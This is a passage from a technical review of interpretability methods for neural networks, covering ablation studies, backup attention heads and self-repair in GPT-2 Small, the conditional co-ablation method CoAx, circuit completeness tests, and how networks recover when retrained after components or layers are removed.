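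Random controls do not reveal the harm that intact components cause when they respond to the loss. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, the margin fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favoured the correct name while the circuit was intact, but favoured the wrong one after it was ablated. They therefore accounted for about 1.1 of the 4.75 drop.

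Khemais found a more striking case in another network trained on the lookup task. Ablating one head made the network misread 93% of plain keys as coded, but it still answered 96.3% of coded prompts correctly. When Khemais ablated both the head and the MLP in its layer, the network answered 99.7% of plain prompts correctly and treated 97.7% of coded keys as plain. The head may have been preventing the MLP from decoding plain keys, although the experiment did not test this directly. Either way, the network needed the head to answer plain prompts only when the MLP was intact.

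### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so a test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause. This is an example of overdetermination, a term that usually refers to causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017).

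In the worked example, a and b overdetermine the decision on input A, because either is enough to keep the score positive, but they do not overdetermine the score itself, which falls by 0.8 when either is lost. Mueller points out that the effects of components in neural networks often add up like this, so each has a measurable effect. Ablating one component would reveal less of its role if a later neuron were already near its maximum output, because losing one of two strong inputs would then hardly change that output. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of such simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

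In preemption, by contrast, one cause acts before another can. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption because one component performs the function and another takes over when the first is removed.

Mueller argues that a single ablation would find the active component and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. If Billy is the backup and his aim is good enough, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw. Similarly, GPT-2 Small performed almost as well after its three name movers were ablated.

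A component can also affect something the output depends on without affecting the output. In another of Mueller's examples, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder causes him to duck, and his survival depends on ducking, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Researchers who keep only the components that change a model's final answer can therefore miss earlier steps in the computation.

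Mueller illustrates this with the small model Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. An earlier analysis had found a direction in one layer that promotes the next number, but not how the model computes that number. Mueller measured effects on that direction instead of on the final answer, and found directions earlier in the model that respond first to individual numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.

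### Necessary for which input?

Ablation studies usually report an average over many prompts. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that this average does not establish necessity, which is the counterfactual claim that the output on a particular prompt would have been different without the component.

In the worked example, ablating both a and b changes the decision on input A but not on input B. If 10 prompts in a test set of 100 resemble A and the rest resemble B, accuracy falls by only 10 percentage points, although the network needs at least one of the two components for every prompt like A. With 90 prompts like A, the same ablation would lower accuracy by 90 points. The network is the same in both cases, so the average drop depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the role of the components.

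A counterfactual also has to specify what stays fixed. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating the name movers did about three times as much damage when the backup heads could not respond. The smaller effect, with the backups responding, measures how much the working model immediately depends on the name movers, and the larger one measures how much it would depend on them without that help.

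Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for immediate necessity in a network with fixed weights, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the component and compare the outputs. Mueller had noted in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. It is harder to decide what "without the component" means. Joshi and colleagues' formula for necessity sets the component to zero, which can itself cause some of the damage.

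## Experiments that reveal compensating components

A model may answer as well after an ablation as before because the ablated component did nothing, or because other components compensated for its loss. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by also holding another component at its normal output, so that it can't compensate, or by ablating it too, much as neuroscientists make a second lesion in an animal that has recovered from the first.

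### Four networks with the same ablation result

Suppose ablating component A doesn't change the score of the correct answer, and an experimenter suspects that component B compensated for the loss. At least four kinds of network would give this result. The table shows how far the score falls after each intervention, and a negative number means that it rises. Freezing B means holding its output at the value it had in the intact network.

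| Network | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate A, freeze B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B affects the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B each supply 1 unit, and 1 unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A supplies 1 unit, and B supplies it once A is gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A adds 1 unit, and B subtracts 1 while A is present | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Freezing B changes the result only if B responds to the loss of A, as a backup or a counterweight does. Ablating both A and B harms performance only if B can supply the answer, as a backup or a redundant partner can. An experimenter who runs all four interventions can therefore tell the networks apart.

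In GPT-2 Small, where A is the three name movers and B is the eight known backups, freezing the backups roughly tripled the damage from ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues also found that ablating the name movers alone lowered the margin by 0.28, ablating the backups alone lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. This pattern is closest to the third row.

Joint effects like this one have a standard expansion. For two components, it is:

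*effect of ablating both = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + interaction*

*1.30 = 0.28 + 0.30 + 0.72*

If the two groups worked independently, the interaction would be about zero, and the researchers found roughly this result when they used the same numbers of random heads. A positive interaction shows that one component's effect depends on the other, but it doesn't show how. In the table, the interaction is 1 for the redundant pair, the backup and the counterweight.

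### Conditional co-ablation

An experimenter often has no particular B in mind. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have far more. Gong and colleagues reduce the search with a method they call conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set, S, of components already known to matter. CoAx then tests every other component, u, with S present and with S missing:

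1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each u alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits.
4. Ablate each u in addition to S, and record how the logits change from step 3.

The score is the growth in u's effect:

*score(u) = E(effect of u with S missing) − E(effect of u with S present)*

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. E is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. An ablation that lowers one logit by 2 and leaves the other alone has an E of 1. If it lowers both by 2, E is 0 because neither token's probability changes.

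Backups and redundant partners get positive scores, because they matter more once S is gone. A component that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. The counterweight in the table would get a negative score, since ablating it has an effect only while A is present.

CoAx needs two runs per candidate plus the two reference runs, for a total of 284 runs for the 141 heads outside the primary set. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

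### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their proof constructs a network with these logits:

*logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w*

Here w is the signal that promotes the right answer. The value q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 if an experimenter ablates it. The network also contains an irrelevant component, n, whose activation is normally 1 but which doesn't appear in the equation.

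In the intact network, q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup or slightly changing its activation therefore changes nothing, and the same is true of n. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three measurements must be the same for both.

Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The backup then supplies the whole signal, so ablating it removes w, while ablating n still has no effect. CoAx therefore gives the backup a positive score and n a score of zero.

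The interaction expansion explains what the score picks up. If S contains one component, s, then:

*effect of u with s missing = effect of u alone + interaction of u and s*

If S contains a second component, t, the right-hand side gains the interaction of u and t and the interaction of all three components. Ablating S as a block measures only the sum of these terms. The terms can cancel, so a low score doesn't prove that u is independent of every member of S.

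### Finding the known backups

To test CoAx, the researchers gave it the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How heads were ranked | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
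| Best gradient-based estimate | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers missing | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. However, only four of the eight known backups were among CoAx's top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. When only 8 of 141 candidates are correct, a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still include several wrong heads in its shortlist.

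The researchers tested whether any equally damaging ablation would expose the same heads, which would make CoAx less useful. They searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, effect on the whole output and depth in the network. When these groups were used as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

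Wang and colleagues originally identified the known backups by ablating the name movers, so those backups are not a neutral test set. Gong and colleagues therefore chose another set of likely backups based on attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. This set contained five heads, three of which were already known backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on the new set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

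The backups in GPT-2 Small are also easier to find than the one in the proof. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked the name movers' activity gave 0.93 without any ablation. This shows that information about pairs of components in the intact model can be almost as useful as CoAx. The result is consistent with the proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time.

### Eight other models and the missing first step

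No other model in the study had a list of known backups. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, the researchers used the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The researchers ablated these four together with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest, and measured the damage on new sequences.

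In all eight models, ablating the induction heads together with ten heads chosen by CoAx did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as ablating them with ten random heads. Choosing the ten heads by their single-ablation effects did more damage than CoAx in three of the models, and a gradient-based ranking did slightly better than CoAx on average across model families. The test shows that CoAx finds important heads in many models. It is weak evidence that those heads compensate, because a head that matters just as much in the intact model would also add to the damage.

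CoAx's main limit is that the analyst must supply the first set of components. Supplying just one of the three name movers was enough to find the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.74. An analyst who knows nothing about how a model performs a task has no first set to supply. Single ablations may not reveal one, because a component with a good backup can look unimportant. Direct effects are a better starting point for components near the output.

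### Freezing later components

Freezing everything after the ablated component at its intact outputs blocks all compensation, so the drop in the score is the component's direct effect. This requires one extra run on each prompt and enough memory to store the intact outputs.

Freezing only the suspects measures how much of the repair depends on them:

*repair carried by u = margin with S ablated − margin with S ablated and u frozen*

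Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze eight heads at a time, choosing the heads in different ways. The table gives averages over four sets of prompts.

| Heads frozen | Further fall in margin | Known backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| CoAx's top eight | 0.90 | 4 |
| Eight most active alongside the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the gradient-based estimate | 1.36 | 0 |
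| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The heads chosen by gradient included no known backups, yet freezing them did more than twice as much harm as freezing all eight known backups. Counterweights could explain this, because a frozen counterweight keeps opposing the answer at full strength. Freezing can show that a head's response to the loss helps the model, but only a joint ablation can show whether the head is a second source of the answer.

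The researchers also compared CoAx scores with how much of the repair each head accounted for, in 12 cases: four kinds of primary set, each with three sentence or sequence patterns. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. CoAx is therefore more convincing as a way to identify heads that may compensate than as a measure of how much each one does.

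Researchers can also freeze the final rescaling of the residual stream and the similar rescaling inside each layer. Holding both at their values from the intact model raised CoAx's ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling had not produced the result.

### A state the network never enters

Freezing creates a combination of outputs that no prompt would produce in the unmodified model. After the name movers are removed, the frozen backups still give the small outputs they gave when the name movers were working. Under a full freeze, no later component can change its output in response to this mismatch, but under a partial freeze the unfrozen components do, which may account for some of the measured fall. Freezing is therefore a good way to measure what a component contributes, but not what would happen if the working model lost it.

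Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the interaction that arises when one component takes its value from a different prompt. The bound depends on how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the model's activity changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation adds the effects of the two changes, the interaction is zero. Choosing very similar prompts keeps both changes small.

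Their results also suggest caution about testing methods on transformers compiled directly from short programs, which researchers sometimes use because the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs. A method could do well on these networks and still fail on a trained model with strong interactions.

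### Removing and inserting the same connection

Experimenters can also find alternatives by comparing removal with insertion. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how several inputs can combine at one receiving component. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums them. The experimenter removes or inserts one input at a time by swapping values between two prompts, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for whole heads.

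| Type of gate | Remove one of two inputs | Insert one of two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Testing every connection in both directions can identify OR gates without trying every pair, and takes about twice as much computation as removal alone. Chen and colleagues checked their classification on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much harm as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing the second did considerably more harm. The inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected if they substitute for one another.

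The classification depends partly on how many connections the experimenter includes in each circuit. A connection counts as part of an OR gate if it is in the circuit found by insertion but not in the one found by removal, so a larger insertion circuit would seem to contain more OR gates. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the two circuits equal numbers of connections. Insertion also restores only what a component supplies in the intact model, so it suits redundant components but misses a backup that is inactive until something fails.

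### Tests of a whole circuit

When researchers propose a circuit for a behaviour, they can test it in three ways:

- For sufficiency, often called faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with the intact model.
- For necessity, they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running.
- For completeness, they ablate the same part of the circuit twice, once in the whole model and once with everything outside the circuit already ablated. A complete circuit should respond as the whole model does.

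Suppose component A produces an answer and component B takes over perfectly when A is removed. The circuit containing only A passes the sufficiency test because A can produce the answer alone, but it fails the necessity test because the model still produces the answer through B when A is gone. It also fails the completeness test, since ablating A removes the answer in the isolated circuit but not in the whole model.

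Wang and colleagues introduced this completeness test with their circuit for the indirect object task. The isolated circuit's margin differed from the full model's by only 13%. Completeness is harder to establish, because the circuit should match the model after any subset of its heads is removed, and 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could test only some of these subsets, and the circuit failed the hardest tests. Other researchers, including Chen and colleagues, use "completeness" for the necessity test, which needs only one ablation but can't show how the circuit responds to partial damage.

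Some researchers also want a circuit to be minimal. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual test, which is to ablate parts of the circuit at random and see whether behaviour changes. If experimenters ablate only one head at a time, they may discard the backups as unnecessary. Similarly, Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that passes a sufficiency test needs only one input from each OR gate. The choice of input can depend on the order of the search or its random starting point, so two searches of the same model may return different circuits.

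Gong and colleagues tested completeness in only one way, by removing the name movers. They defined incompleteness as the difference between how much the margin fell in the whole model and how much it fell in the isolated circuit. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

This is a clear improvement, but a low score doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the loss of the name movers reduced incompleteness to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. The circuit with the known backups scored 0.30, worse than either. The researchers also ablated the name movers together with each set of eight heads and compared the results with those from ablating the name movers and the known backups. CoAx's choice came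 closer to the known-backup results than the heads with the largest effects did, but its margins were only slightly closer than those from random heads.

A circuit can also outperform the model it came from. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), keeping only a circuit of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the model's margin, while keeping a random set of similar size did no better than keeping none. An enlarged circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. This suggests that some of the ablated heads normally oppose the answer, so a circuit that leaves them out doesn't fully describe how the model behaves.

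### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made circuits easier to isolate. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average output.

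These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. They passed the sufficiency test by design, and ablating them severely reduced the models' performance. If the rest of a model had been able to compensate, performance should have dropped much less. The researchers didn't measure self-repair in the ordinary models, so the result doesn't show that sparse weights prevent it.

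One of the circuits still contained redundancy. To determine how many brackets to close, the model writes a list's nesting depth to one position in the residual stream, and two successive attention layers contribute to that value. Replacing the second layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the first's raised the model's overall loss by 0.0007, whereas setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004. The researchers therefore left the second layer out of their description and strengthened the first to compensate. The simplified circuit does the task but omits a part that the intact model uses.

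Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with any value the component took during training, instead of its average. A circuit that works only when all other components are held at their averages may depend on those constant values.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary for a task simply because every task needs it. Li and Subramani (May 2026) tested for this by checking whether circuits recur across examples of one task and differ between tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, logic, the indirect object task and science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

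The experimenters did this with two methods of scoring importance, for two sizes of unit. Consistency is the median share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much further accuracy on a task falls when they ablate that task's circuit rather than another task's.

| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
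| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large units were consistent but barely specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but barely consistent. The large-unit circuits overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, all six shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks that probably do general work most tasks need. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value does not explain the pattern.

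The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when both were found with integrated gradients. Experimenters using different methods could therefore each find a necessary circuit for the same task but identify quite different parts of the model.

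The study did not test for compensation, and both methods score units without first ablating a primary set, so they may miss backup units. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect object task left accuracy on that task unchanged. Those neurons may be unimportant, or other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss. Freezing the later components during the same ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

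### A protocol

To test whether a component is unused or has a substitute, an experimenter can work through these steps on the same prompts, recording the size of the margin as well as the answer:

1. Ablate the component alone. A large fall suggests immediate necessity, subject to the controls in step 4. If the fall is small, continue.
2. Repeat the ablation with all later components frozen. If the fall grows, later components were compensating, and freezing them in smaller groups can show which. If it stays small, the component may still be redundant or work mainly through later components, so continue in either case.
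3. Ablate the component jointly with each suspected substitute, and ablate each substitute alone. If there are no suspects, use CoAx to rank the other components. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects, with a large total fall, points to a backup or a redundant partner.
4. Repeat the ablations with control sets that match the originals in size, type and depth, and where possible in the damage they do alone. Measure an unrelated task too. If the controls produce the same pattern, the result probably reflects general damage.

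## Retraining a network after ablation

To test whether a component is permanently necessary, experimenters ablate it, train the rest of the network further and check whether the behaviour returns. Networks often regain most of what they lost within one or two epochs (complete passes through the training data). This recovery shows that the remaining parts can learn the function, but it provides little evidence about what the ablated component did before.

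### How training moves a function to other units

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on some examples and calculate the loss, a measure of its error.
2. Calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
3. Move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose two units, A and B, feed an output that should equal 1:

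*output = w_A × activity of A + w_B × activity of B*

Both units have an activity of 1. In the intact network, w_A is 1 and w_B is 0, so A supplies the whole output. There is no error, and therefore no weight changes. An experimenter then sets A's activity to 0 and keeps it there. The output falls to 0, and if the loss is half the squared error, each training step changes B's weight by this amount:

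*change in w_B = learning rate × (1 − output) × activity of B*

With a learning rate of 0.5, w_B rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After three steps, B supplies 87.5% of what A used to supply.

If B's activity had been 0.2, each step would have removed 2% of the remaining error. Three steps would have restored about 6% of the output, and restoring 87% would have taken about 100 steps. A supplied the whole output in both intact networks, so the difference in recovery comes entirely from B. A unit that already responds to the right inputs can take over quickly. In a larger network, training also changes the weights that feed into B, so B can start responding to inputs it did not respond to before.

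Recovery after retraining measures how replaceable a component is for a particular amount of training, dataset, and set of trainable weights. A network that has not recovered after three steps might recover after 100. The experimenter has to hold the ablated component at its substitute value throughout, or training may rebuild it. The experimenter also has to give an intact copy the same extra training for comparison, because it may improve too.

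### Relearning in damaged networks

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski damaged a small network that had learned to link written words to their meanings, then retrained it. It relearned the words faster than it had first learned them. Words they left out of the retraining also improved, because each weight helped to store many words. The surviving weights evidently still held much of the original knowledge, so the network was not learning from scratch.

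In 1996, David Plaut retrained a damaged reading network to explore how therapists might help patients after brain damage. The location of the damage affected how much the network relearned and how far the improvement spread to untrained words. A network can therefore recover better from one lesion than from another, even when both cause the same initial deficit.

Later experimenters returned to the comparison with brains. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, ablated groups of neurons in a robot's control network without retraining it, and found that no single group's loss completely destroyed an action. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, added retraining. They concentrated on the two layers of VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, where ablation did the most damage. They removed a quarter of the filters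 (units that detect visual patterns) in one of these layers, froze the earlier layers and trained the rest.

After Meyes and colleagues retrained the network for one epoch, its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among its five best guesses) was within one percentage point of the original. In one layer, the initial drop varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters were removed, but the recovery varied little, so even the filters whose removal did the most immediate damage were mostly replaceable. The researchers then alternated between ablation and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and the network still recovered to within four points of its original accuracy.

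The result also depends on which weights may change. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes a recurrent network with an added module modelled on the cerebellum. After disabling the module's pathway, the researchers retrained only the readout, the final weights that turn the network's activity into an answer. The network recovered partly on a task that required comparing a stimulus with an earlier one, but on a parity task it stayed close to chance at most levels of difficulty. This shows that the readout was not merely mismatched to the altered activity, though the network might still have recovered if the researchers had also retrained the recurrent weights, which they kept fixed.

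### Remove and retrain

Experimenters can also retrain a network after removing parts of its input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to check methods meant to identify the most important pixels in an image. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they replace the supposedly important pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, then train new networks from random starting weights. If the pixels held information that the new networks can't find elsewhere, accuracy should fall.

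The image classifier ResNet-50 was right 76.68% of the time on intact images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels without retraining reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from showing the network a kind of image it had never seen. A substituted value can similarly exaggerate the damage from ablating a component.

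Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the answer. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the uninformative inputs look important. With retraining, accuracy fell only once they began to remove the informative ones.

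The researchers acknowledge the objection that the retrained network is a different network. Suppose two pixels each reveal the correct label and the original network uses only the first. If an experimenter removes that pixel and trains a new network, it can learn to use the second and do just as well. The first pixel would then seem unimportant, although the original network depended on it completely. To address this, the researchers remove increasing amounts of the input and look for a sudden drop in performance when the last redundant source disappears. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but it can't show which source the original network used.

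The same objection applies, less strongly, to retraining a network after ablating a component. The surviving weights start from their trained values, so the retrained network keeps much of the original. But retraining changes those weights, so the network may end up doing the task in a way the original never used.

### Where a removed concept reappears

Few studies have traced where a lost function reappears in a network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to do so in three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. After retraining the model for up to eight epochs, they ranked the neurons again.

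The table shows average F1 scores over three runs. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Intact | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
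| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability and regained most of it within two epochs. The researchers take this drop to confirm that they had removed the most important neurons. In DistilGPT2, however, removing the same number of random neurons did over four times as much damage as removing the selected ones. Removing half of a model's neurons can also cause general damage, so DistilBERT's drop is weak evidence that the place-name neurons had a special role in the task.

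Lo and colleagues also conclude that rapid recovery is specific to the loss of concept neurons, because DistilGPT2 took longer to return to its original score after random removal. But random removal had lowered its score more, and the model then gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, compared with 0.069 after losing concept neurons). Its final score after losing the place-name neurons was higher than the intact model's. The intact model had trained on the task for only three epochs, so some of this gain was probably ordinary learning.

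To find where the concept had gone, the researchers calculated the share of each layer's surviving neurons that ranked in the upper half for place names. In DistilBERT, this share fell from 22% to 9% in the last layer and rose from 14% to 20% two layers earlier. The researchers describe this as a move from later layers to earlier ones. GPT-2 doesn't fit that description well, because the share in its last layer rose from 0.8% to 11%. For DistilGPT2, the paper gives two different figures for the last layer of the intact model, 26% and 7%, so it is unclear which way the concept moved.

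The ranking only compares neurons with one another, so some of the remaining neurons will rank highly even if none responds to place names as strongly as the removed ones did. A strong response also doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron. Ablating the neurons that seem to have relearned the concept would test whether the recovered performance depends on them.

### Neurons that already held similar concepts

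The researchers suggest that some neurons were "primed" to relearn place names because they already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded strongly to words including "Egyptian" and "Bronze". After two epochs, it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, the five words it responded to most strongly included "Maltese", "Malaysian" and, again, "Bronze", so it had acquired a new concept without entirely losing the old one.

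To measure priming, Lo and colleagues compared the words that most activated each neuron before the removal with the words that most activated it after retraining. They converted the words into vectors that represent their meanings, averaged the vectors in each set, and calculated how closely the two averages aligned. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship. In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have high scores.

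Gradient descent makes this plausible, since unit B in the earlier example took over faster when it was already active on the right input. The evidence is less clear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 whether or not they had relearned the concept, so a high score may only mean that a neuron had changed little. When the researchers removed neurons for people's names from DistilBERT, the concept ended up strongest in the last two layers, where the average similarity scores were only 0.11 and 0.04. The researchers warn against drawing a definite link.

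A change of role is easier to see in a circuit that researchers already understand. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 Small further on the indirect object task without ablating anything. After three epochs, one of the backup name movers behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Training can therefore turn a backup head into a main one even when the existing main heads are intact, so finding this change in a network retrained after ablation does not prove that the ablation caused it.

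The same researchers trained the model on sentences that ended with the wrong name, which made the name movers stop copying the right one. A few epochs of training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism. The model was recovering from bad training and still had all its original heads. When those heads have been removed, retraining cannot restore the old mechanism and has to form a substitute from the remaining parts.

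### Recovery after the loss of whole layers

Developers often remove layers from language models to make them smaller and faster, then retrain them to repair the damage. The amount of damage depends on which layers they remove. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two ways of finding layers that look redundant, which were copying one layer's weights over another's and swapping the positions of two layers. In Qwen3-8B, removing one to three layers chosen by the swapping test raised perplexity by 2.5% to 10%, compared with 11% to 48% for layers chosen by the copying test. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the layers chosen by either test did about equal damage. All of these results were measured without retraining.

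Garcia cites earlier work in which some models lost up to half their layers with little harm after brief retraining. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that how well a pruned model recovers depends heavily on the test. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and retrained them on answers written by the intact versions. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4% on tasks where it had to write an answer, such as solving maths problems or writing code.

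The training data mattered too. With one set of prompts, the Llama model kept 91.4% of its accuracy on the multiple-choice tests when it learned from the intact model's answers, but only 65.5% when it learned from the answers supplied with the prompts. An experimenter who had tried only the supplied answers would have judged the missing layers much harder to replace.

To give the models a better chance on maths, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on problems like those in the test. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the intact model scored 79.3%. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against an intact score of 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%. The researchers also tested a separate model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. It kept about half of the original accuracy on the same test.

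These results make it unlikely that the shortfall comes from too few trainable weights or unsuitable data alone. It may occur because a model with fewer layers can perform fewer operations in sequence, and retraining the remaining weights doesn't restore the lost depth. The researchers do not claim that full recovery is impossible, and no finite experiment could establish that. It is therefore more accurate to call the layers hard to replace with this retraining budget than permanently necessary.

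*Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) reports that a pruned model scores 58.83 when the repair acts on attention and 57.00 when it acts only on the MLPs. The small difference suggests that repairing either one can recover much of the loss.

### Suppressing a component during training

Retraining begins with a network that developed with the component in place, so a researcher has to intervene earlier to test whether an ability can develop without it. Barez and colleagues make this point about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. These heads form early in training, at about the time the model gets sharply better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Ablating them in the finished model shows what that model needs, but not whether their formation caused the improvement.

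Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model while removing most of the incentive to form induction heads. When a pair of neighbouring tokens recurred in a text, they excluded the second token from the loss, which affected 31.7% of tokens. Early in training, the altered model continued random repeated sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normal model. A control that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop was not due simply to computing the loss on fewer tokens.

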